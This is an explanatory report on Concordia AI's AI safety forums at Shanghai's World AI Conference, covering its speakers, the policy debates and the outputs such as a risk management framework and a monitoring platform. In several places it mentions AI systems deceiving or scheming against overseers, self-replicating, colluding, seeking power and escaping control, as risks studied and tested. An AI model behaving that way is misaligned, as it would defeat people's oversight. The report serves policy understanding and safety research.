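# Concordia AI's safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai

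## What is Concordia AI, and why does it hold a safety forum at WAIC?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Every July since 2024, it has run a safety forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a Shanghai event that combines a trade exhibition, official meetings and more than 100 forums. Concordia AI's forum deals mostly with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the severe harms such models might cause. One such harm is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

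Concordia AI wrote most of the public record of its forums. Chinese state media, Shanghai's government and foreign analysts confirm a good deal about WAIC but less about Concordia AI.

### The organisation

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and still runs it. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a contributor's profile on a Singapore government site. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists Tse as an affiliate. According to its profile, *Brian Tse*, Tse has studied at Harvard, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, and wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter. The profile calls the company "Concordia Consulting", probably an older name.

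At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Tse introduced Concordia AI as "a Beijing-based social enterprise", in remarks that Concordia AI later published. The term roughly means a business with a social aim and doesn't specify how the organization is registered. Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a "startup", and the host of Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) called it "an independent Beijing-based organization". None of these sources gives a founding date, a legal form or a funder, and it is hard to judge Concordia AI's independence without knowing who funds it.

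Concordia AI has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Much of its output is research for readers abroad: a newsletter called *AI Safety in China*, a yearly report on the state of AI safety in China, and a similar report on Singapore. The newsletter's home page also lists a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, through which Concordia AI runs its own evaluations of leading models.

Tse is an AI Governance Advisor to WAIC and an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to Concordia AI's event page *AI Governance in Singapore*. Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, therefore advises the conference where the organisation holds its forum. Concordia AI was also one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the Seoul summit.

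Concordia AI also holds events in other places and formats. According to its *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*, it hosted an event on frontier AI safety during Singapore AI Research Week 2026, with support from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. During WAIC 2025, it co-hosted a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with partners including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two Tsinghua University centres. The WAIC forum is therefore the public part of its wider work organising events, and Concordia AI could hold the forum elsewhere.

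### How WAIC works

Shanghai launched WAIC in 2018. Wu Qing, then the city's deputy mayor, presented it at a press conference as a platform with national and international ambitions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. By 2024, nine government ministries and agencies were hosting it with the city, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024). The conference's full name now includes its diplomatic part, the "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance".

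Products take up most of the floor space. For 2026 the organisers expected more than 1,100 companies on over 100,000 square metres, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026). Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, attended and wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that crowds gathered around humanoid robots in the exhibition hall and that leaders gave speeches in a separate building across the street.

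Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes three tiers of forums at WAIC 2025. The Main Forum, in effect an extension of the opening ceremony, ranked highest and had backing from several ministries. Next were two plenary sessions on the first day, one on scientific frontiers and one on development and safety. The remaining events, over 100 of them, were smaller forums. The Concordia forum belongs to this last group, which is so large that a place on the programme is no sign of special favour. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. For 2026, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) put the total number of forums at 158.

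It is less clear who formally backs the forum. Concordia AI writes that it "hosted" the events of 2024 and 2025, and its accounts name no guiding or supporting bodies. By contrast, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) gives a full list for the forum it ran at WAIC 2026. The programme in I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026) lists the WAIC Organizing Committee Office first, as "guiding organization", followed by three organisers, Huawei as co-organiser, and six supporters, four of them United Nations bodies. The Concordia forum may well come under the same committee, but this is an inference from the I-AIIG forum.

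There is some outside evidence of official goodwill. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the 2024 forum. *AI 안전 거버넌스 성과 상하이서 집중 발표* (2026), a Korean-language item from China's state broadcaster CRI, covered a "Frontier AI and Agent Safety Forum" that gathered some 20 experts and policymakers on the morning of 19 July. CRI's summary doesn't name the host, but the forum's title is almost the same as that of Concordia AI's event, and Concordia AI launched a new version of its monitoring platform at WAIC that day.

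WAIC's political rank has risen quickly over the life of the forum:

| WAIC | Most senior Chinese speaker at the opening | Name of the Concordia forum |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 July 2024 | Premier Li Qiang | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum |
| 26–28 July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | AI Safety and Governance Forum |
| 17–20 July 2026 | President Xi Jinping | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum |

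Li is the second-ranked official in China, and no one of that rank had attended the conference before 2024, according to Concordia AI. Law firm Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024) confirms that the premier appeared that year. In 2026, Xi became the first Chinese president to speak there in person, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also came, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

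All of this raises the standing of the conference as a whole, but it is not an endorsement of any single forum. Even the authority of WAIC's flagship documents is uncertain. When the 2025 conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals, Concordia AI cautioned that the plan was issued in WAIC's name, not directly by the central government, and that no public body was in charge of carrying it out.

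### The institutions around the forum, and a difficult word

Three Chinese institutions appear repeatedly at WAIC's safety events. One is Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that builds models and studies their safety. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is known for a "45-degree law", the principle that safety should advance in step with capability.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government-affiliated institute that tests models, advises on policy and helps write standards. It also works with the AI Industry Alliance, where Tse is an expert member, to promote voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies.

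The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of leading institutions, is the youngest. It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence "a pivotal moment for China's frontier AI governance". At WAIC 2025 it ran the plenary on development and safety, where an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government supported its founding institutions. According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support. A year later, also during WAIC, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening on frontier AI and critical infrastructure (I-AIIG, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue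 on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026).

Much of the discussion at these events concerns "red lines", capabilities or behaviours that an AI system must not reach or show. More of it depends on the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean preventing a model from deceiving its developers, protecting a power grid from hackers, or both. The English title of the CAICT-backed commitments avoids this ambiguity by using both words, "Security and Safety".

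"Controllable" (可控) is similarly broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's collection that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) has a narrower meaning, so analysts watch for it in leaders' speeches.

The ambiguity probably helps a forum like Concordia AI's exist. An official can open a meeting on AI *anquan* without taking a view on whether machines might escape human control, so the official's presence is weaker evidence of agreement.

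### A first attempt in Hong Kong

On 9 December 2023, seven months before its first WAIC forum, Concordia AI tried out the format by chairing a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Sub-Forum at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) organised the conference, and HKUST lists several Tsinghua institutes and UNESCO's regional office for East Asia among the supporting bodies. Concordia AI was therefore already working within a reputable event run by other organisations.

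Concordia AI says thirteen guests spoke. They came from Chinese universities, companies including Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft Research Asia, foreign think tanks, and Singapore's government. Concordia AI asked them what scientists and developers can do for frontier AI safety, and how national policymakers and the international community can work together on it. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, gave the opening remarks. At the end, Concordia AI released a draft report in Chinese on best practices for frontier AI developers, which it wrote with two Tsinghua centres and the governance research centre of Shanghai AI Lab.

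The earlier event had nearly every feature of the later forums: a senior Chinese scientist to open it, foreign companies and academics alongside Chinese ones, Tse as moderator, and a co-written document to hand out at the end. The government became involved when the forum moved to WAIC.

### The case for a domestic, official venue

Concordia AI's staff have spoken plainly about one aim, which is to change how foreigners see China's attitude to AI risk. Kwan Yee Ng, then its senior programme manager, told the Carnegie Council podcast in 2024 that influential voices had cast AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks. In *Op-Ed*, an article for Time magazine, Tse attacks the same belief because it gives American companies and officials an excuse to race. A public forum where Chinese scientists discuss catastrophic risk is useful evidence against that belief.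 In Seoul, Tse also called for an international testing network covering every key hub of frontier development, which would have to include China.

*Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, is the nearest thing to a statement of strategy for the forum's effect inside China, although it is much older than the forum and covers a different subject. It dates from about 2018, judging by its references, and was later edited. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation that helped start effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. One author appears in the text only as "Ben", evidently the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd. The guide also draws on several weeks of research by an unnamed expert who had studied at Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong and worked for J.P. Morgan in Hong Kong.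 Tse has the same background, so Tse very likely contributed to the guide.

The guide argues against "outreach" in China because public messages are hard to take back and a bad first impression can spoil years of later work. Translation had already caused trouble. The first Chinese rendering of "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled a political ideology, and one candidate for "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. The political danger was greater, because the one-party state is often wary of non-governmental groups that seek grassroots change, and a blacklisting would be almost irreversible. The guide argues instead for "a small number of strong connections with experts in China", and says that any Chinese version of the movement would need materials written from scratch by people who know the country well.

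The guide is about effective altruism. When it was written, no AI safety forum existed and, according to the guide, no Chinese organisation worked explicitly on long-term AI safety. Applying its reasoning to WAIC is therefore an inference, which has three steps.

If foreign ideas reach China badly translated and politically suspect, Chinese scientists will persuade Chinese officials better than foreign advocates can. Chinese leaders do listen to their own experts. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on AI in April 2025. But they also meet with foreign scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, visited in July 2025 and met a vice minister of science and Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo. Concordia AI's practice fits a weaker form of the claim, in which foreign scientists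 do get a hearing, but at Chinese events and alongside Chinese colleagues.

Holding the forum at WAIC also provides political cover. A researcher who warns of uncontrollable AI at a small private group's meeting has reason to worry about how it will look, but the same warning is ordinary professional business at a conference that the premier has opened. This is supported by Sacks's observation in DigiChina that speakers on the official stages use careful language that companies interpret as policy guidance and may gain from following, while the smaller forums go deeper into the problems. The drawback is that a host who depends on an official platform has good reason to stay within official vocabulary and little reason to criticise the government.

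That leaves repeated contact, on the view that people who share a stage each year will come to work together. Foreign speakers at the 2024 forum made a related argument. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured "safety in parallel", in which American and Chinese experts compare practices first and leaders agree later, if at all.

The most concrete evidence that the forum builds working relationships involves Shanghai AI Lab. Zhou Bowen spoke at the Hong Kong sub-forum in 2023 as a Tsinghua professor and closed the WAIC forum in 2024 as director of the lab. In 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a risk management framework together. But Concordia AI had already co-written a report with the lab's governance centre in 2023, before it had held any forum at WAIC, so the relationship may be as much a cause of the forum as a result of it.

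## Who has spoken at the forums, and what did they argue?

Concordia AI's recap of the first WAIC forum lists 26 speakers, most of them academics or think-tank researchers. Fifteen worked for Chinese institutions, including four from Shanghai AI Lab, which sent more speakers than any other institution. The other eleven came from abroad, about half of them from the United States.

### The 2024 forum

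Concordia AI held the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum on 5 July 2024, the second day of the conference. The programme's four themes were safety research, safety testing, guidance (mainly national rules) and international cooperation. Concordia AI staff chaired every discussion.

Zhuang Mudi, the Shanghai official who opened the forum, cited China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States signed at a British summit in 2023. Zhuang said the city would explore testing for large models, set up regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) and support safety researchers. In Concordia AI's summary, these promises concern local industry policy and include nothing about loss of control.

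Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, presented an interim scientific review of AI risks and said that current techniques do too little to reduce them. He called for agreed risk thresholds, early warning systems and more funding for AI that is "safe by design", meaning that developers build safety in from the start. Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, called for models whose workings people can interpret, technical standards, and control over the values that models learn.

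Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, focused on how easily attackers can defeat existing safeguards with inputs designed to make a model misbehave. One remedy Song described is activation steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal signals while it runs, rather than training it to refuse requests. Song also wanted systems with provable guarantees.

Song then joined three Chinese researchers on a panel. All four agreed that existing alignment methods can't ensure that a model is safe, but their concerns differed. Yang Yaodong of Peking University feared systems that copy or improve themselves without human help. Song feared agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that adopt dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, while pursuing a harmless goal. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted ways to detect harmful behaviour from inside the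 model. Shao Jing, who led Shanghai AI Lab's large-model safety team, expected the risks to grow most in particular fields, such as scientific research.

The testing session was more practical. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large American developers founded. He advised testers to measure marginal risk, meaning how much more harm a person could do with the model than with, say, a web search. He also wanted them to test whole systems as well as models on their own, and to allow for how small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's answer.

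Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI research institute, presented its AI Safety Benchmark, which covered red lines and social ethics that quarter. Wei argued that third-party testers provide a public good and lower the cost of safety for companies. CAICT is such a tester, so Wei had an interest in the argument, but the argument is reasonable because a shared test saves each company from inventing its own. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab thought researchers still understood the risks of large models poorly and needed more rigorous methods. Meserole asked for a "shared vocabulary", so that a term like "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) means the same thing in every country.

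### How much effort should go into safety?

Two speakers specified what share of AI research and development developers should devote to safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, proposed 10%. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. A developer would spend one yuan on safety for every nine on other AI research and development under Zhang's proposal, compared with one for every two at the share Ji supported.

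They spoke in different sessions, and Concordia AI reports no exchange between them and no calculation behind either figure. Concordia AI translates Zhang Ya-Qin's spending category as "safety/security", the two meanings of *anquan*. If both count, a company could reach much of its 10% with ordinary cybersecurity, and the percentage would be a poor measure of work on loss of control. Zhang Ya-Qin did mention loss of control, along with existential risk from artificial general intelligence, and he proposed red lines and tiered rules alongside the spending target.

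In the closing speech, Zhou Bowen presented the "45-degree law", which says that AI safety should improve at the same rate as capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, equal progress produces a line at 45 degrees, and the line is flatter if safety lags. Zhou's colleague Wang Yingchun had earlier explained the idea as a ratio of roughly one to one. Unlike the percentages, which measure effort, the law measures results, so a laboratory might meet it with 5% of its budget or fall short with 50%.

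"One to one" is more of a guiding principle than a standard, because nobody has a unit in which a gain in safety equals a gain in, for example, programming ability. It is also unclear what a developer should do when its safety work falls behind. It could restore the balance by slowing capability work or speeding up safety work, but only slowing capability work would make it lose ground to competitors. Zhou asked for balanced investment in safety and capability and suggested yellow lines (warnings) and red lines, which at least imply a point at which a developer should stop.

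Zhou added detail to the scheme a year later, in a speech at WAIC 2025's science plenary. According to Concordia AI, Zhou proposed a scale from L1 to L5 that attaches safety requirements to levels of general ability. A system at L4, "Architect", could exceed 99% of human experts in many fields and would need "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to be safe. Requirements set by level are easier to check than a slope, but someone would still have to devise a test for "evolutionary reflective capabilities".

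The laboratory also announced SafeWork, a set of projects to put the principle into practice. One uses formal verification, or mathematical proof, to check that code written by AI agents meets its specification. Another is a model that the laboratory trained to reason about safety before answering, using extra reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

At the same conference, Huo Fupeng of the Chinese government's National Development and Reform Commission cited the law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. Developers don't seem to be following the law, however. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

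### Rules at home and between countries

Speakers in 2024 differed most sharply over regulation. Many governments favour a risk-based approach, in which regulators sort AI systems by the harm they might do and put stricter duties on the riskier ones. The European Union's AI Act works this way, and Zhang Ya-Qin's tiers and Bengio's thresholds follow similar reasoning. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, pointed to limits in that approach and said China was pursuing a "value-based" strategy instead.

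According to Concordia AI's summary, the strategy separates immediate risks from uncertain future effects, weighs short-term needs against long-term ones, and covers AI development, the services built on AI and the infrastructure that supports it. It is hard to tell what a regulator would do differently as a result, and separating immediate risks from uncertain future effects already involves a judgement about risk.

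Zhang Linghan's other remarks make the motive clearer. Zhang described China as a "leading follower", close to the front but not at it, and said its law should help the technology grow while setting out reasonable legal responsibility. A country in that position would probably put lighter duties on its frontier developers than Bengio wanted. Zhang also hoped a future national AI law would be a "calling card" for China's model abroad.

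The foreign speakers in that session mostly denied that governments have to choose between safety and growth. Ruimin He, Singapore's chief AI officer, called innovation versus regulation a false dichotomy. Mark Nitzberg, who runs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, made a similar point and added that people wrongly equate red lines with a pause in AI development. Gaël Varoquaux, of the French research institute Inria, listed the harms France was trying to prevent: misinformation, privacy leaks, bias and too much power in too few companies. His list didn't include loss of control, so the Chinese side was not alone in focusing on nearer harms.

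The main question about international cooperation was whether governments or experts should move first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared "safety in parallel", which starts with experts comparing practices, with "safety by agreement", in which national leaders negotiate common commitments and their countries then carry them out. Sheehan argued that leaders might not be able to agree soon, and that the experts' exchanges could help prepare for an agreement.

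Working in parallel requires very little trust. An American laboratory can adopt a good Chinese test, or a Chinese laboratory an American one, without either government having to check that the other is keeping a promise. But nobody is bound, so if a laboratory gains by skipping a precaution, a record of friendly exchanges gives other countries no way to stop it.

Other speakers wanted more formal international arrangements. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention, a treaty in which countries accept broad principles first and negotiate detailed protocols later. The UN's climate treaty followed this pattern. Robert Trager of Oxford wanted international safety standards, with a reporting system that would give countries a reason to adopt them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for a central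 AI office at the United Nations, modelled on the EU's.

Cass-Beggs also warned that people underestimate how fast AI is moving, which is the best argument against waiting for experts to build trust. But pursuing a treaty that the major powers aren't ready to sign wouldn't save time either. Xue Lan, who heads I-AIIG at Tsinghua, and Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, both acknowledged that Washington and Beijing may have expected different things from their official AI talks. They also valued expert meetings outside government channels, a position close to Sheehan's. Concordia AI reported the launch of a China–US AI dialogue only in May 2026, nearly two years later. The delay fits Sheehan's view that top-level agreement would be slow, though it doesn't prove that expert exchanges helped bring the dialogue about.

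### The 2025 forum and the events around it

Concordia AI held its second forum, the AI Safety and Governance Forum, in July 2025. In its newsletter on the conference, Concordia AI names none of the speakers, but it mentions a brief Chinese summary on WeChat and promises a full account with videos in a later post. The newsletter is mostly about other events held that week, so readers can easily mistake speeches at those events for speeches at Concordia AI's forum.

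Geoffrey Hinton held a dialogue with Zhou Bowen at the Scientific Frontier Plenary of the 2025 World AI Conference on 26 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). Hinton also gave a keynote at the Main Forum and took part in the plenary on development and safety.

Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, also spoke at the Main Forum, arguing that AI was beginning to improve itself. Once AI ran its own training, Zheng said, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". According to Concordia AI, Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. At the development and safety plenary, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

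The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate meeting of scientists, ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, before the conference opened. It produced the "Shanghai Consensus", which says that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. Hinton, Bengio, Xue Lan and Brian Tse signed it, but it isn't a product of the WAIC forum.

### The 2026 forum

The third forum, the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, took place on 19 July 2026. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), a report by the state television network CCTV, lists the themes as monitoring frontier AI risks, handling agents that go out of control, and risk management from a global perspective. It says the speakers came from UN bodies, leading AI companies in China and abroad, international think tanks and Chinese research institutes.

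Concordia AI listed five speakers in the heading of its August write-up: Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill. Nelson is an American sociologist who led the White House science office under President Biden, and Gill is the UN secretary-general's technology envoy. The heading also lists their subjects as open weights, recursive self-improvement and global AI governance, but doesn't match them to individual speakers.

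The fullest press account is Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), which the state news agency Xinhua carried on its site. Bengio told the forum that AI's gains were increasingly concentrated in reasoning, programming, scientific research and acting independently, and that safeguards might not keep pace. Programming and research are also the skills required for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same. If safeguards already lag behind human-led progress, a faster cycle would leave them further behind.

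The newspaper's coverage was mainly about agents, which can act on their mistakes rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, told the reporter that most people think only of regulating the AI itself, which is just part of the problem. An agent depends on a model, data, tools, access permissions and a business process, and a fault in any of them can set off others. Du therefore thinks the old approach of finding and patching a single flaw no longer works, and that nobody in finance, electricity, government or research should take "usable" to mean "safe to use". Du said this in an interview, not in a speech at the forum.

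Wei Kai, quoted in the newspaper's passage on the forum, called evaluation a "compass" for the technology and a link between new research and its use in industry. Unnamed experts cited in the same report said that testing an agent once before launch isn't enough and that checks must continue while it runs. In practice that means knowing which agent is acting, limiting what it can reach, logging what it does and stepping in quickly when it behaves oddly. Tse said governments should first see the risks clearly, then prevent them systematically, and then coordinate rules.

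The best-documented debate on open weights took place two days earlier, at WAIC's Science Frontier Forum on 17 July. Shanghai AI Lab ran that event, with the science ministry as its guiding body. Bengio (by video) and Zhou Bowen also spoke there, so it is easy to confuse with Concordia's forum. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone download, alter and run the model, and can't take it back.

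Science and Technology Daily's *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (2026) reports that Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, leaned strongly towards openness. Wu found it hard to imagine a future in which powerful AI stays closed and outsiders know nothing about how it works, but conceded that some knowledge is dangerous once it spreads. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge replied, in effect, that the useful question is how to open a model. Mindermann would remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from the training data, because it is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Mindermann would also have cloud providers check users' identities and limit the riskiest abilities to people they trust. The filtering still protects people after a model is released, but the identity checks don't work once someone runs the model on their own hardware.

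### What changed, and who was missing

In 2024, agents and self-improvement came up only as worries that a few researchers raised. By 2026, agents were in the forum's title and self-improvement was in Concordia AI's headline. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued at the 2024 forum that transparency helps safety through better datasets and scientific review. Two years later, "open weights" came first in Concordia AI's list of subjects. Testing was still a theme in 2026, but so were continuous monitoring and emergency response, which suggests that the organisers now expect some failures to get past the tests.

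Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan appeared at the forum in both 2024 and 2026, and Wei Kai very probably did too. Zhou and Wei also have formal roles in making China's rules. Zhou chairs the AI safety group of TC260, China's main standards body in the field, and Wei is one of its vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", much the same message as in the 2024 closing speech.

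Concordia AI's session-by-session recap of the 2024 forum lists no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or any other Chinese company that builds models. Solaiman was the only company employee. Meserole represented an industry body, and Zhang Ya-Qin had left Baidu. Two state-backed labs that build models, Shanghai AI Lab and Gao Wen's Peng Cheng Laboratory, did take part. The Hong Kong trial had included Anthropic and xAI, but the forum lost both when it moved to WAIC, though it gained a Shanghai official. No US government official spoke in 2024 either, and Nitzberg, an academic, explained American policy.

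The companies may have returned since. CCTV reports that senior people from leading Chinese and foreign AI companies took part in 2026, but it doesn't name them. None of the five speakers named in Concordia AI's headline works for a commercial developer.

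## What have the forums produced, and have they given safety work standing in China?

Concordia AI times many of its publications for WAIC but has launched only some of them at its own forum. The clearest list of launches is from the 2026 forum. CCTV counted five research results and described them by type: technical tools, grading standards, emergency plans and an overview of the industry. Economic Information Daily named three: version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a database of more than 200 benchmarks for measuring AI risks, and a draft report on emergency response. The industry overview is probably *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, which Concordia AI had published online five days earlier.

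Shanghai AI Lab released the most substantial document of 2025, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, with Concordia AI as co-author. Zhou Bowen announced it among the SafeWork projects at the science plenary, not at Concordia AI's forum.

| Output | Where it came out | Concordia AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and companion tests | WAIC 2025, with Shanghai AI Lab's SafeWork projects | Co-author of the framework, contributor to the tests |
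| China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework | WAIC 2025, CnAISDA's plenary | None reported |
| Reports on AI safety in China and in Singapore | WAIC 2025 | Author |
| State of AI Safety in China (2026) | Online, 14 July 2026 | Author |
| Monitoring platform 2.0, benchmark database, draft emergency response report | Concordia forum, 19 July 2026 | Publisher, with unnamed partners |

### The risk management framework

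The framework is a voluntary guide for companies that build general-purpose models. It covers the whole process of managing a severe risk, from identifying it and setting thresholds to testing, mitigation and internal governance. Concordia AI lists seven risk areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research and development, in which AI improves AI without adequate human direction
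- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model misleads the people overseeing it
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between AI systems

The last four concern loss of control more than misuse.

Each area has a yellow line, which is an early warning indicator, and a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards and control how it deploys the model. Past the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The red line adds a stopping point that Zhou's 45-degree law lacked, though no regulator enforces that limit.

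The companion report applied these thresholds to 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign. None crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were good enough at changing people's minds to be in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models reached it for self-replication or deception. The testers couldn't rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. All these results depend on the thresholds, which the authors set themselves.

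*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a follow-up from February, adds tests of agents that drift into unsafe behaviour as they expand their own memory and tools. It also tests self-replication when computing resources are scarce, and proposes countermeasures.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls the 2025 release a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception or weapons of mass destruction. It notes that Shanghai AI Lab used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute, but judges the Chinese work far less mature than its American and British equivalents.

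Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and argued that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us". Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objects that a substantial part of the safety testing by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, checks that models conform to the Communist Party's definitions of safety. None of the framework's seven areas concerns political content. The framework is therefore good evidence of what one state-backed laboratory worries about, but weaker evidence of what China as a whole cares about.

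### The monitoring platform and the emergency report

The monitoring platform tracks models that have already been released. By July 2026 it covered more than 80 models from 16 companies and five types of risk: cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The platform's first report, in 2025, did not cover manipulation.

Each model gets a Risk Index for each type of risk. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the GPT and Claude families have consistently low indices, though they are among the most capable models in the world. The index must therefore give credit for safeguards as well as measure dangerous ability, so a very capable model that refuses dangerous requests can score lower than a weaker one that complies with them.

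The platform's headline figure is the "cumulative maximum", the highest index any model has reached so far. If the record for loss of control were 40 and three new models scored 25, 30 and 60 (invented numbers), the record would rise 50% to 60, even though two of the three models scored below the old record.

The first report found that the records rose over one year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched the new version of the platform three weeks earlier, so changes in the tests may account for part of that increase.

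A cumulative maximum can never fall, so it is a poor guide to whether developers are improving, though it suits catastrophic risks because one dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster. The trends for individual model families are a better guide to improvement, and some are encouraging. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes followed by declines.

The emergency response report, a draft for public comment, covers what should happen after a frontier model has created a danger, including who responds and with what capacity. WAIC's Global AI Governance Action Plan had already called for emergency response measures in 2025, so Concordia AI was adding detail to an official agenda at least as much as setting one.

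### Officials and state media

If the forums have made safety work a normal, respectable activity in China, one would expect officials to take part, state media to report it and state-backed bodies to put their names to joint work. One would also expect official rules to take up similar concerns later, and companies to change what they do. By late 2026 there was some evidence of all five, but much less that the forums caused them.

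Zhuang Mudi, who opened the forum in 2024, is the only Chinese government official clearly recorded as appearing on the forum's own stage. CCTV mentions "decision-makers" at the 2026 forum without saying who they were. In 2025 the more senior officials went to CnAISDA's plenary instead, where Shanghai's executive vice mayor, Wu Wei, gave the opening speech.

By Concordia AI's count, the number of safety and governance forums barely grew, from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025, but safety gained a more prominent place. The three main forums in 2024 covered global governance, industry and science, and the CnAISDA session in 2025 was the first main forum to focus explicitly on safety.

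At least three of the 158 forums in 2026 dealt with AI safety or governance, though the record doesn't give a comparable total. One was Concordia AI's. Tsinghua's I-AIIG held a governance forum with more than 300 participants. At another forum, a centre at Fudan University released a report on the risks of superintelligence, according to CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026). The count excludes CnAISDA's closed-door evening for some 70 people. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language magazine, found safety and governance prominent throughout the conference, including in Xi's speech. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

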